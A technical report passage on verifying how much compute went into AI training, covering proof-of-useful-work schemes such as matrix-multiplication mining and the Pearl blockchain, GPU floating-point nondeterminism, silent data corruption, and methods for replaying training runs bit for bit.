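A valid SEDULity block is much better evidence of compute than a high accuracy score. It shows that somebody ran a stage of known length for a particular miner after a known moment. If each stage has the same chance p of winning, N valid blocks suggest about N/p stages, with a typical relative error of 1/√N, as for hash puzzles. But the stages need not have produced anything useful to the customer. While a miner waits for its next task, it may repeat an old stage from saved weights with a new seed, which takes as much compute as the original run.

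The scheme would be difficult to use for a very large model. If a stage were as long as one of the reference run's checkpoint segments, every other miner would need 50,000 GPUs for 83 minutes to check a single block. Large language models are also often trained on most of their data only once, so a stage that is one complete pass through the data could be the entire run.

*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) describes a scheme for inference, which means running a finished model to answer queries. Miners run a public model with fresh random numbers from the blockchain and attach a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that shows the answer is correct and reveals nothing else. The network can check this proof without running the model again.

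Their security condition is that a miner has no significant shortcut after it learns the random numbers, whatever it prepared beforehand. They argue mathematically that a common type of image-generating model meets this condition. For language models, they offer experimental evidence. When they added slight noise to the input of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, two runs on the same prompt gave different text after five tokens more than 99% of the time. However, their condition measures the longest sequence of operations that must happen one after another. A wider model can do many more operations in parallel without making that sequence much longer, so the condition is closer to setting a minimum time than a minimum number of FLOP.

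### Turning matrix multiplication into a puzzle

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, wrote in 2019 that efficient useful work was "probably not feasible". Komargodski and colleagues argue that it is feasible for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, such as a layer's inputs by its weights. Komargodski and colleagues estimate that matrix multiplication makes up at least 50%, and often 70% to 80%, of the computing load in training.

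In their scheme, the miner chooses two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and wants their product. It does the following:

1. It hashes a fresh seed from the blockchain together with A and B, and uses the result to generate two matrices of random noise, E and F.
2. It computes the noisy product C′ = (A + E) × (B + F), one small block at a time.
3. It hashes the intermediate results of this multiplication. If the hash is below a target, the miner wins.
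4. It removes the noise from C′ to get A × B.

The noise prevents the miner from choosing an easy product or reusing an old one. Removing it takes some algebra:

A × B = C′ − A × F − E × (B + F)

For example, with ordinary numbers instead of matrices, if A = 3, B = 5, E = 2 and F = 4, then C′ is 5 × 9 = 45. Subtracting 3 × 4 = 12 and 2 × 9 = 18 leaves 15, which is 3 × 5.

If the noise matrices were completely random, each of the two subtracted terms would take another full multiplication to compute. An honest miner would then do three multiplications, while a miner that did not need the answer could stop after the first. The scheme avoids this by using low-rank noise, which means that E is the product of a matrix with only r columns and a matrix with only r rows, where r is much smaller than n. F has the same form.

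The miner can compute A × F by multiplying A by the tall matrix and then the result by the wide one. This takes 2n²r multiplications of single numbers, n²r for each product, instead of n³. Adding and removing all the noise takes six such products, or 6n²r multiplications. For n = 8,192 and r = 64, that is 4.7% of the n³ in the main multiplication, and the percentage falls as the matrices get larger.

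But the simple structure creates a new shortcut. If a miner chose matrices A and B that contain only zeros, C′ would be E × F, which the miner could compute using only thin products. The scheme therefore hashes intermediate results instead of the final one.

Programs usually multiply large matrices by dividing them into square tiles, here with r rows and r columns. To compute each tile of the answer, the program multiplies pairs of tiles and adds each product to a running sum. With n = 8,192 and r = 64, the answer has 16,384 tiles, and each takes 128 additions, for a total of 2,097,152 intermediate sums. The all-zeros miner can compute E × F quickly, but the puzzle requires every intermediate sum, and each sum depends on tiles of noise that are completely random when taken individually.

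### What the matrix puzzle assumes

The noise tiles are not independent, because they all come from the same few thin matrices. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that exploiting the relationships between tiles would take as much work as doing the multiplication. Formally, they assume that no algorithm can find all the running sums for two random rank-r matrices in fewer than about n^(ω+1)/r steps, where n^ω is the number of steps needed to multiply an n-by-r matrix by an r-by-n one.

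For small enough r, the best known methods have ω = 2, so the assumed minimum is n³/r. No miner can do less, because it has to write down the running sums, which contain n³/r numbers in total. But an honest miner using the ordinary method does n³ multiplications, which is r times more. With r = 64, a miner could in theory use fast multiplication algorithms to do the job with up to roughly 64 times less arithmetic. Komargodski and colleagues expect such algorithms to remain impractical, because they have large hidden overhead or need too much memory.

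This gap matters more to someone measuring compute than to a blockchain. If every miner uses the ordinary method, the competition is fair even if a better method exists in theory. But a verifier that converts solutions into an operation count is accurate only if the prover has no method that takes fewer operations than the ordinary one. The conjecture about related tiles is also new and could be refuted. The 3SUM hypothesis lasted about three decades before an AI model found an algorithm that refuted it.

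If these assumptions hold, the scheme is well suited to counting operations. In one version, the miner hashes every running sum separately, and each hash is a lottery ticket. With r = 64, each ticket represents 524,288 operations (64³ multiplications and as many additions). The number of tickets is exactly proportional to the amount of arithmetic, unlike in the Lihu scheme.

A run as large as the reference run would produce about 1.9 × 10^20 tickets if it consisted entirely of such multiplications. If one ticket in 2 × 10^16 won, the prover would have about 9,500 winning tickets, and the verifier could use them to estimate the total number of tickets to within about 1%. As with hash puzzles, this can only support a claim that the prover did at least a certain amount of computation.

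### The costs for the verifier and the miner

In its basic form, the scheme requires the verifier to repeat the winning multiplication. The miner sends A and B, and the verifier generates the noise, recomputes the running sums and compares the hashes. This takes about as much work as the original multiplication, but verification takes less work than mining overall because nobody checks the products that do not win.

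Miners can reduce the verifier's work further with a SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a longer computation gave the stated result. One type also keeps A and B secret, which would matter to a company that does not want to reveal its weights. Producing the proof is extra work, but a miner has to do it only after winning.

In a conference version with the same title, Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) measured how much the scheme slows ordinary work. They used matrix sizes from two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, with 8-bit whole numbers and r = 64. They compared the scheme with cuBLAS, a standard library for fast matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs.

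| Layer | cuBLAS (ms) | With mining (ms) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, attention output | 3.52 | 4.39 | 25% |
| Llama, attention input | 4.79 | 5.46 | 14% |
| Llama, feed-forward, first part | 26.21 | 28.25 | 8% |
| DeepSeek, attention output | 5.44 | 7.31 | 34% |
| Llama, feed-forward, second part | 10.68 | 13.90 | 30% |

The extra time is lowest for the largest multiplication, as the theory predicts. Removing the noise from that multiplication took about 3.2 milliseconds, longer than hashing A and B and adding the noise combined. If matrix multiplication makes up 50% to 80% of a workload, these figures imply that the whole workload would take roughly 4% to 27% longer. On the two feed-forward layers, the mining version was faster than the multiplication routine used by vLLM, a popular program for running language models, so operators who use that routine might not notice a slowdown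 there.

The scheme's need for exact arithmetic is a larger obstacle for AI training. It works with whole numbers, where adding noise and subtracting it again leaves exactly the original product. Developers usually train large models with floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. Rounding would leave traces of the noise in the product and could change the hashed running sums. Komargodski and Weinstein list a floating-point version as an open problem.

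They do suggest a possible starting point, in which the miner would multiply A by a random rotation matrix R and B by R's inverse instead of adding noise. The rotations cancel in the final product, so nothing has to be removed afterward, but they still scramble the running sums. This version fails if A and B contain only zeros, so it would have to exclude such matrices. Its security also depends on another new conjecture.

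### Pearl

One public blockchain, Pearl, runs the scheme. Developed by Pearl Research Labs, it started operating on 27 April 2026, according to Philpot (2026), writing for the mining site Hashrate Index. The mining pool AlphaMine's *What is Pearl?* (2026) describes the software as an adaptation of an existing Bitcoin program, released under a permissive license. Pearl also has a plugin for vLLM, and in November 2026 its developer released a white paper that presents mining as extra income from AI inference and training, according to Basis Desk's *Pearl Unveils AI Proof-of-Useful-Work Blockchain* (2026).

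Pearl uses matrices of integers from −64 to 64. The miner commits to the matrices, adds the noise, multiplies the noisy matrices and hashes the intermediate results, much as in the original scheme. To check a winning block, a verifier confirms that the numbers are in range and match the commitment, then recomputes only the winning tile. For n = 8,192 and r = 64, recomputing one tile would take about 34 million multiplications, compared with 550 billion for the whole product.

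Pearl's check doesn't require the matrices to come from an AI model. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, tested this by writing a miner that multiplies random matrices. At an artificially low difficulty, all 20 of its proofs passed. On the live network, a mining pool accepted 44 of its shares, which are partial solutions that show a miner is working. Pearl's own reference miner also generates random matrices, and the original scheme openly lets miners choose their inputs.

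Basu estimates that Pearl's network had the computing power of about 320,000 GPUs in mid-2026 and concludes that it did no useful AI computation. The evidence is good but indirect. Basu looked at 8,012 machines in one pool, which had about 21% of the network's computing power, and found no text associated with AI software in the most common mining program. The program also used only 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of GPU memory, while Basu expects a language model with matrices of the same size to need 16 to 40.

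This strongly suggests that most miners were multiplying random numbers, but it can't rule out useful work in the rest of the network. Miners can use the same multiplication for mining and inference. A model description on FriendliAI, a site that hosts AI models, explains how to convert a language model's weights to Pearl's number format, so that the product both helps answer a user's prompt and gives the miner a share.

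Miners have a financial reason not to run inference while mining, because Basu estimates that it would reduce mining speed by 10% to 30%. A statistical test could catch the simplest random matrices, because real weights cluster around zero while the miners' numbers are spread evenly. But Basu generated random numbers that imitated this clustering with almost no extra computation.

Pearl's blocks are therefore evidence that somebody multiplied matrices, but not of what the multiplication was for. A company could use them to support a claim that its chips did at least a certain number of operations, but not to show that those operations trained a particular model. A contractor paid to train a model could submit proofs from random matrices instead.

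### Which schemes need exact arithmetic

A scheme that compares hashes works only if the verifier's computer gets exactly the same numbers as the miner's.

| Scheme | What the verifier checks | Does the arithmetic have to match exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Deep-Learning, PoLe | Accuracy on test data | No, although tiny differences could decide a close contest |
| Lihu and colleagues | A nonce made from weights and weight changes | Yes, in floating-point training |
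| SEDULity | A hash of the weights after a stage | Yes, in floating-point training |
| Wong and colleagues | A proof that the model gave this answer | Yes, once the query and random numbers are fixed |
| Matrix multiplication, Pearl | A hash of intermediate results | Yes, but whole numbers make this easy |

Basu's experiments show that whole-number calculations are easier to check. The pool accepted shares from both an NVIDIA and an AMD GPU, although the chips have different designs and use different software. Whole-number addition gives the same total in any order, so the chips did not have to add the numbers in the same order.

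In a footnote, Cao and colleagues suggest handling floating-point differences by requiring all miners to use the same software versions, or by comparing only the most significant bits of each number. They then assume that a verifier can reproduce the training. Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method for proving who trained a model, instead accepts a replay that is close enough to the original.

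## Why does the same training code give different results on GPUs?

A floating-point sum, unlike a whole-number sum, can depend on the order of addition, because the computer rounds after each operation. A GPU divides every long sum among thousands of small processors, and the way it combines their partial sums can change for several reasons. Two honest runs with the same code, data and seeds can therefore end with different weights and so different hashes.

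### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets its size, like a number in scientific notation. FP16, a 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant binary digits. Just above 1, neighboring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart. Near 65,504, the largest number in the format, they are 32 apart.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a system for reproducing GPU arithmetic on ordinary processors, illustrates the problem by adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if −65,504 and 1 are added first, the exact sum, −65,503, can't be represented in FP16 and rounds to −65,504, so adding 65,504 gives 0. Addition is called non-associative when the result depends on how the numbers are grouped.

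Chips that train AI models usually multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running sum in about 32 bits, which makes the errors smaller without removing them. In another example from Badash and colleagues, the chip multiplies two lists element by element and adds the products:

(65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) + (−65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001)

The exact answer is 0.002. Near 65,504, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 to 65,504 changes nothing. The result depends on how many of the small products meet a large one before the large ones cancel:

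- Adding the two large products first gives 0.002.
- Adding from left to right gives 0.001.
- Adding the first two products, then the last two, then the two subtotals gives 0.

NVIDIA's A100 GPU returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0. The cause of this gap is unclear, because Badash and colleagues found that both GPUs add numbers in the same structure.

Rounding the final sum back to 16 bits hides many of these differences, but not all. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32 bits. The total is almost exactly halfway between two adjacent FP16 numbers, 23.375 and 23.390625, so the order of addition determines which one the sum rounds to.

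### Sources of different results

A computation is bitwise reproducible if it gives exactly the same bits each time. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing repeatability on one machine with agreement between different kinds of hardware. The "deterministic mode" in most AI software provides only repeatability on one machine.

| Source of difference | Can two runs on the same hardware differ? | Can software fix it? |
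|---|---|---|
| Parallel sums that finish in varying order | Yes | Yes, by fixing the order |
| Choice of GPU program at run time | Sometimes | Yes, by fixing the choice |
| Batch size and division of the model | Only if the settings change | Yes, by keeping the original order of addition |
| Communication between chips | Yes, if the network changes | Yes, by fixing the route and method |
| GPU generation | No | Only by avoiding or imitating the chip's own method |
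| Silent data corruption | Yes | No, but it can detect some errors |

In some operations, each group of GPU threads adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The finishing order depends on small delays in reading memory, which vary from run to run. In *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of ByteDance's training clusters, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated one such operation, scatter-add, on the same inputs. The results varied by up to about 0.003 on either side of their average. With the order fixed, every repetition gave identical bits.

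Many other operations already repeat exactly. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) tested 44 cases on one NVIDIA T4 GPU, including matrix multiplications, attention and a complete transformer block. All 44 gave identical bits on repeated launches, but the paper warns against assuming the same of other hardware.

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library has many kernels for matrix multiplication, which divide the sums differently, and it selects one based on the GPU's design and the sizes of the matrices. It typically selects the same kernel every time on one GPU, but two generations of GPU may use different kernels, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. Some software instead uses autotuning, which times several kernels and keeps the fastest. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists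 autotuning among the documented causes of varying results. A slight change in the timings can lead to a different kernel being selected on the same machine, but engineers can turn autotuning off.

The choice of kernel depends on matrix size, so the result for one input can depend on how many others the GPU processes with it. According to *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025), multiplying a vector on its own can give different bits from multiplying it as part of a batch. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which changes to batch size, GPU count and GPU generation shifted the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter language model by up to nine percentage points. Those measurements were of a finished model generating text, where one different token can change all the text after it.

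Two training runs with the same settings should have the same batch size. The number of GPUs is more of a problem when the verifier has fewer than the prover, because a sum divided among four GPUs has four partial sums to combine instead of eight if it was divided among eight. Zheng and colleagues compared training over 100 steps on 64 healthy GPUs, 128 healthy GPUs, and 64 GPUs with a hardware fault among them. Changing the number of GPUs altered the loss (the model's measured error) more than the fault did. The training software had also selected different kernels and a different way of dividing the work at each scale.

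Changing the number of GPUs can also change the training data in each batch. Donaghy and colleagues note that ordinary data-loading software orders batches differently when the number of workers changes. A replay would then train on the wrong text at a given step, which is a much larger change than a rounding error.

GPUs also combine their results over a network. When several GPUs hold copies of the model and process different data, they add up their gradients before adjusting the weights. Four GPUs could add theirs in a chain, ((a + b) + c) + d, or in pairs, (a + b) + (c + d). The communication software chooses a pattern to suit the network, and may change it after a network card fails or a link slows down. Zheng and colleagues trained with the same settings on five network layouts, and within 100 steps the losses differed by several thousandths. A prover could therefore get different results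 from the same cluster a week later without changing any code. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a debugging system also used at ByteDance, avoids this by fixing the communication method and layout for both runs.

### Differences between GPU generations

Two generations of GPU can give different results even when they run the same kernel with the same order of instructions. Tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers, do most of the arithmetic in training. NVIDIA does not fully document how they round, so Badash and colleagues worked it out by running carefully chosen numbers through them. For FP16, tensor cores in the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, add the running sum to the first eight products and then add the other eight. Those in the newer Hopper generation add all 16 products and the running sum in one stage. Ampere keeps 24 binary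 digits during the addition, and Hopper keeps 25.

Chips also differ in when they round. Many can compute a × b + c as a single instruction that rounds once, or as two instructions that each round once. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits would compute 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 as 0.00880 if it rounded only at the end, but as 0.01 if it first rounded the product to 5.61. The software that translates a program into machine instructions often makes this choice, and may make it differently for each type of chip.

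Donaghy and colleagues describe two more differences between manufacturers. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random number generators also differ, so the same seed gives different sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. A training transcript therefore has to identify the generator as well as the seed.

These differences do not make results vary between runs on the same machine, but standard settings cannot remove them. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings, but got different results. Software can avoid the hardware's default method, which usually makes it slower, or imitate that method on another chip. Badash and colleagues imitated a GPU's method on an ordinary processor and matched the GPU's output bit for bit in all 100,000 tests,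 each of which multiplied random 16-by-16 matrices.

### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a hardware error makes a chip compute a wrong result without triggering any warning. This is called silent data corruption, and it can affect one run but not the next, even on the same GPU.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a search for such errors during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. The search found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. At that average rate, the 69-million-GPU-hour reference run would have about 36 incidents. The rate fell as engineers removed faulty GPUs, and the rate from the second half of the deployment would give about 20. Both estimates could be too low because the detection system checked only a sample of some operations.

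An honest prover's record of a large run will therefore probably contain mistakes that a replay on healthy hardware does not reproduce. Replaying on the original GPU may not reproduce them either. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run diverged. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs, and the share of replays with a wrong result ranged from one in 100 million to 100%.

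Operators can't easily remove every defective chip before training starts. In the ByteDance study, tests before deployment found only 25% of the defects, and another 40% appeared after about a year of use. Most errors also look like ordinary numbers. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated permanent faults in a data-center GPU, only 1.01% of the corrupted results were infinite or "not a number", the values that training software can easily flag.

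### How small differences grow

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If one weight changes slightly, the model's predictions and the adjustments to its other weights change slightly too, so the next step starts with many small differences instead of one.

Zhou and colleagues describe a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs in which a bug in one kernel occasionally corrupted a few values, depending on thread timing. The loss matched that of a correct run up to step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. Engineers noticed a problem only later, from the size of the gradients, and spent five days looking for the cause without finding it.

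To study this growth without other sources of variation, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of small image-recognition networks. They copied a network partway through training, changed one copy slightly, and then trained both on identical data with exactly repeatable arithmetic. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce two meaningfully different models. When they blended the two sets of weights in different proportions, the blends had a higher error than either model, which suggests that training had reached two separate solutions.

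The same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them after the first 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes led to separate solutions. The distance between the weights also did not grow exponentially, unlike in a simple chaotic system. It is unclear how well these findings apply to large language models, because when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models, those with more pre-training were sometimes more sensitive to small changes.

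In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how real hardware faults affect language model training. They obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model, using software that fixed the order of every operation. The healthy machines all produced identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from a fault.

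In one experiment, Ma and colleagues copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty machine after every step, so errors could not build up. The gradients stayed close, differing by at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's size on the worst machine and by no more than about 1% on 10 of the 15 machines. Ordinary rounding differences may be smaller, since some of the faults made individual values wrong by large factors.

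They then repeated the training without copying the weights. The faulty machines' weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones, although the losses were nearly identical. One machine's weights matched those of its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps, then drifted quickly after its first error. Most of the machines drifted at similar rates even though some made far more errors than others. This suggests that an error only starts the divergence, and the training process itself causes most of the drift that follows.

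The final models can differ about as much as if the developer had shuffled the data differently. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to answer multiple-choice science questions. Models trained on machines whose faults changed the outcome answered 14% to 17% of the questions differently from the model trained on a healthy machine. Changing the data order on a healthy machine altered 18.7% of the answers. Accuracy was similar in every case, so a verifier that compared only loss or accuracy could easily miss the difference.

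If a verifier replayed the whole reference run from its random starting weights, small differences could grow over a million steps and leave it with very different weights, even if the prover was honest. A verifier that replays only the segment after checkpoint 400 starts from the prover's own weights and optimizer state, much as Ma and colleagues' faulty machines received fresh weights after each step. Differences can then grow for at most a thousand steps, and should still be small after the first few.

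## Can a training run be replayed exactly?

A training run can be replayed exactly, at least for a small model whose developer prepared for it. In 2026 Gensyn, a company that builds a network for decentralized training, released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Gensyn designed its training so that anyone can repeat a step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits. This made training about five times slower than with standard software.

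If a replay is exact, the verifier can simply hash its result and compare the hash with the prover's commitment, without having to decide how large a difference an honest prover could produce. To make exact replay possible, the prover can fix the order of every operation or log how it rounded its results. Alternatively, the verifier can imitate the GPUs of a prover that trained as usual.

### Fixing the order of operations

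*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, Gensyn's library, which replaces the standard programs for matrix multiplication and other common operations with versions that always add in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many smaller products, which RepOps adds one after another in a fixed sequence. The entries do not depend on one another, so a GPU can still compute them in any order or all at once.

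For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this leaves almost 17 million separate sums, enough to keep a GPU busy. Smaller matrices leave more of the chip idle. Arun and colleagues found that RepOps took about 200% longer than PyTorch, the standard training software, on matrices 256 wide. On large matrices, it took about 35% longer on a T4 GPU and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090.

Donaghy and colleagues, who trained OPEN-1B, explain that RepOps also has to remove the other differences between manufacturers' chips. When calculating a × b + c, it always rounds a × b before adding c. It replaces extremely small numbers with zero on every chip, as Apple's GPUs do. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on how the chip divides the work.

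The slowdown for whole models varies widely:

| Training task | Hardware | Number format | Time relative to PyTorch | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | One A100 | 32-bit | 1.7× | Arun and colleagues |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | One T4 | 32-bit | 4.7× | Arun and colleagues |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | One A100 | 32-bit | 4.1× | Arun and colleagues |
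| Llama, 8 billion parameters (fine-tuning) | One A100 | 32-bit | 2.3× | Arun and colleagues |
| OPEN-1B | 8 H100s | 16-bit | 12.2× | Donaghy and colleagues |
| OPEN-1B | 8 H100s | Mostly 8-bit integers | 6.8× | Donaghy and colleagues |
| OPEN-1B | 48 H100s | Mostly 8-bit integers | 5.2× | Donaghy and colleagues |

The 32-bit figures understate how much RepOps would slow the training of a large model. Developers usually train large models in 16 bits or fewer, which lets them use tensor cores. According to Badash and colleagues, these circuits are at least ten times faster than a GPU's general-purpose cores for some calculations. But tensor cores add floating-point numbers in an order that depends on the GPU generation, so a library that must also produce identical results on Apple's chips can't rely on them. Doing without tensor cores probably explains most of the twelvefold slowdown in 16-bit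 training.

Integers give the same sum in any order, so RepOps can use tensor cores to speed up integer arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues therefore trained OPEN-1B mostly with 8-bit integers. This choice also affected the model, whose loss at the end of training differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version trained on the same data in the same order.

### Replaying a cluster on one machine

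Arun and colleagues could reproduce only programs that ran on a single GPU. OPEN-1B was trained on 48 H100s for 27.8 days, which also required a fixed order of operations between machines.

Donaghy and colleagues used the seed to arrange the training text into one long sequence before dividing it among the GPUs. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU reads each piece of text, but each training step still uses the same pieces. They also fixed the order in which the GPUs' gradients are added, first within each machine and then between machines. The machines exchange totals in pairs, then in pairs of pairs.

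To replay a step, a single computer works through the 48 GPUs' shares of the work one after another and adds the gradients in the order the cluster used. At the speed measured on one eight-GPU machine, a typical step would take about 15 minutes on one H100. Engineers restarted the training run six times from saved checkpoints and tested repeatability on the cluster by comparing the hashes of the steps that ran twice.

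Communication in a fixed order became slower relative to NVIDIA's standard method as the cluster grew. Adding gradients across machines took 13% longer with two machines, 59% longer with four and 3.5 times as long with six. The last figure exaggerates the trend because a method based on pairs is poorly suited to six machines. Still, the amount of communication grows with the cluster, since every machine sends its entire set of gradients in each round and each doubling of the cluster adds a round. Donaghy and colleagues tested up to six machines, while the reference run would need thousands.

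Hashing the model after every step added six seconds to a step that otherwise took about 22. With hashing included, OPEN-1B trained 6.7 times more slowly than the PyTorch version. A prover could avoid most of the hashing time by hashing only its checkpoints, and Donaghy and colleagues plan to move the hashing onto the GPU.

If the reference run were 5.2 times slower, it would take 300 days instead of 58 and cost about $720 million instead of $139 million. The number of FLOP would stay the same, but the GPU-hours would rise from 69 million to about 360 million. A single GPU could not replay a step, because the 12-terabyte training state would not fit in its memory. Even if it fit, the arithmetic would take about two weeks at the RepOps speed.

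### Using the same hardware

Much of this overhead comes from requiring bit-identical results on every manufacturer's chips. If the verifier uses the same type of GPU as the prover, the tensor cores can add numbers as they normally do, and the software only has to combine their results the same way every time.

Additions in a fixed order can also run in parallel. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* compares sequential addition with pairwise addition. Adding 4,096 numbers one after another takes 4,095 steps, each of which must wait for the one before. Adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on, takes 12 rounds. Both methods do 4,095 additions, and each method gives the same bits every time if its order of additions never changes.

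The paper adds this pairing to Triton, a widely used language for writing GPU programs. Of 27 programs tested on H100 and GB300 GPUs, 19 ran within 10% of the speed they reached when the compiler could choose the order, and five were faster. For matrix multiplication, the paper cites a speed loss of about 20% when engineers rewrote the programs so that their results did not depend on batch size.

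Attention is harder, because many parts of its backward pass add to the same gradients. Fast programs let each part add its contribution as soon as it finishes, so the order can vary between runs. When *DASH* (2026) repeated one backward pass ten times, the gradients varied by about 0.0001, while a version with a fixed order gave bit-for-bit identical gradients. Earlier fixed-order versions either read some of the data twice or stored all the contributions and added them afterward. *DASH* schedules the work to keep the GPU busy while preserving the order.

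Matching the original hardware and software is a burden for the verifier. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior*, PyTorch guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform. Even a GPU driver update can change the exact results, because the driver sometimes translates the program into its final machine instructions. The training transcript would therefore have to specify the whole software stack, and an inspector checking a three-year-old run would also need to find GPUs of the same generation.

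### Recording how the prover rounded

Srivastava and colleagues developed a method that works across several types of GPU without fixing the order of operations. The prover calculates in 64 bits and rounds to 32 bits after every layer, in the forward and backward passes. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the last few digits of a 64-bit number, so rounding removes them.

This fails when two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to two decimal places. The prover gets 2.34501, which rounds to 2.35, while the verifier gets 2.34499, which rounds to 2.34. Rounding has increased the difference from 0.00002 to 0.01. The prover therefore logs that it rounded up, and the verifier rounds up too, so both get 2.35.

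If the verifier copied every rounding decision, it would introduce new errors. Suppose the prover gets 2.34001 and the verifier gets 2.33999. Both should round to 2.34. But the prover reaches 2.34 by rounding down, and if the verifier also rounded down, it would get 2.33. To prevent this, the prover writes "ignore" whenever its result is already close to the rounded value.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on two models. They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23 million parameters, from scratch on 50,000 small images. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. Each prover and verifier used an A40, a Titan XP or an RTX 2080 Ti. In every pairing of these GPUs, the verifier finished with exactly the prover's weights. When the verifier rounded without using the log, its weights diverged from the prover's.

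| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Prover's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log at one byte per decision | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Rounding decisions the verifier had to correct | About 25 | About 21 |

The prover takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as it would to train without the rounding and logging. That baseline may already use 64-bit calculation, in which case the figure leaves out the time that the higher precision adds. Srivastava and colleagues list this added time as a limitation.

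Large models already train somewhat like this. Tensor cores keep running sums in about 32 bits and the software then rounds them to 16, so the log might slow training less. But a 32-bit number has fewer spare digits beyond 16 bits than a 64-bit number has beyond 32, so more results would land on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and need correcting.

Storage is a bigger problem. GPT-2's log takes up about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the reference run's log would fill 650 petabytes, more than 50 times as much as its thousand checkpoints. The true figure would be much higher, because a model with 10^12 parameters computes far more intermediate results per token than GPT-2. A prover whose own GPUs gave repeatable results could keep only the checkpoints and regenerate the log for whichever segment the verifier chose.

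The verifier needs almost none of the log. In the GPT-2 test, the prover recorded about 92 million decisions per step, and the verifier needed only about 21 of them. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded off six more binary digits, the verifier needed none. But it is hard for the prover to know in advance which decisions will matter on a GPU it has never used.

The log also lets a dishonest prover choose among slightly different models. If it knows which GPU the verifier will use, it can find the borderline results and choose how to round each one, which gives it 2^n possible models for n borderline results. But it still has to do the agreed training on the agreed data, so this choice doesn't help it exaggerate its compute. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the GPU altered the final weights less than 1% as much as changing the order of the data did.

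Later work has moved away from rounding logs. Arun and colleagues object that differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay within the spare digits. They developed RepOps partly to avoid storing and sending the logs. Srivastava and colleagues left training on several GPUs to future work. Two of them, Srivastava and Boneh, later helped build Hawkeye, which requires no log.

### Imitating the prover's GPU

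Hawkeye lets the prover train at full speed with its usual software, while the verifier reproduces the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues chose test inputs so that each possible tensor core design would produce a different answer.

The order of addition was the hardest part. A tensor core adds 16 products to a running sum, and some of these 17 numbers might form a group that it adds first. To test a possible group, Badash and colleagues did the following:

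1. They gave the numbers in the group huge values, half of them negative, so that the group's total was zero.
2. They gave all the other numbers tiny values and recorded the result.
3. They replaced the huge values with zeros, ran the calculation again and compared the two results.

If the chip adds the group first, the huge values cancel before the tiny ones are added, and the results match. Otherwise, adding a huge value to the tiny ones rounds some of them away, which changes the result. Badash and colleagues tried every possible group and found that Ampere GPUs add in two stages and Hopper GPUs in one.

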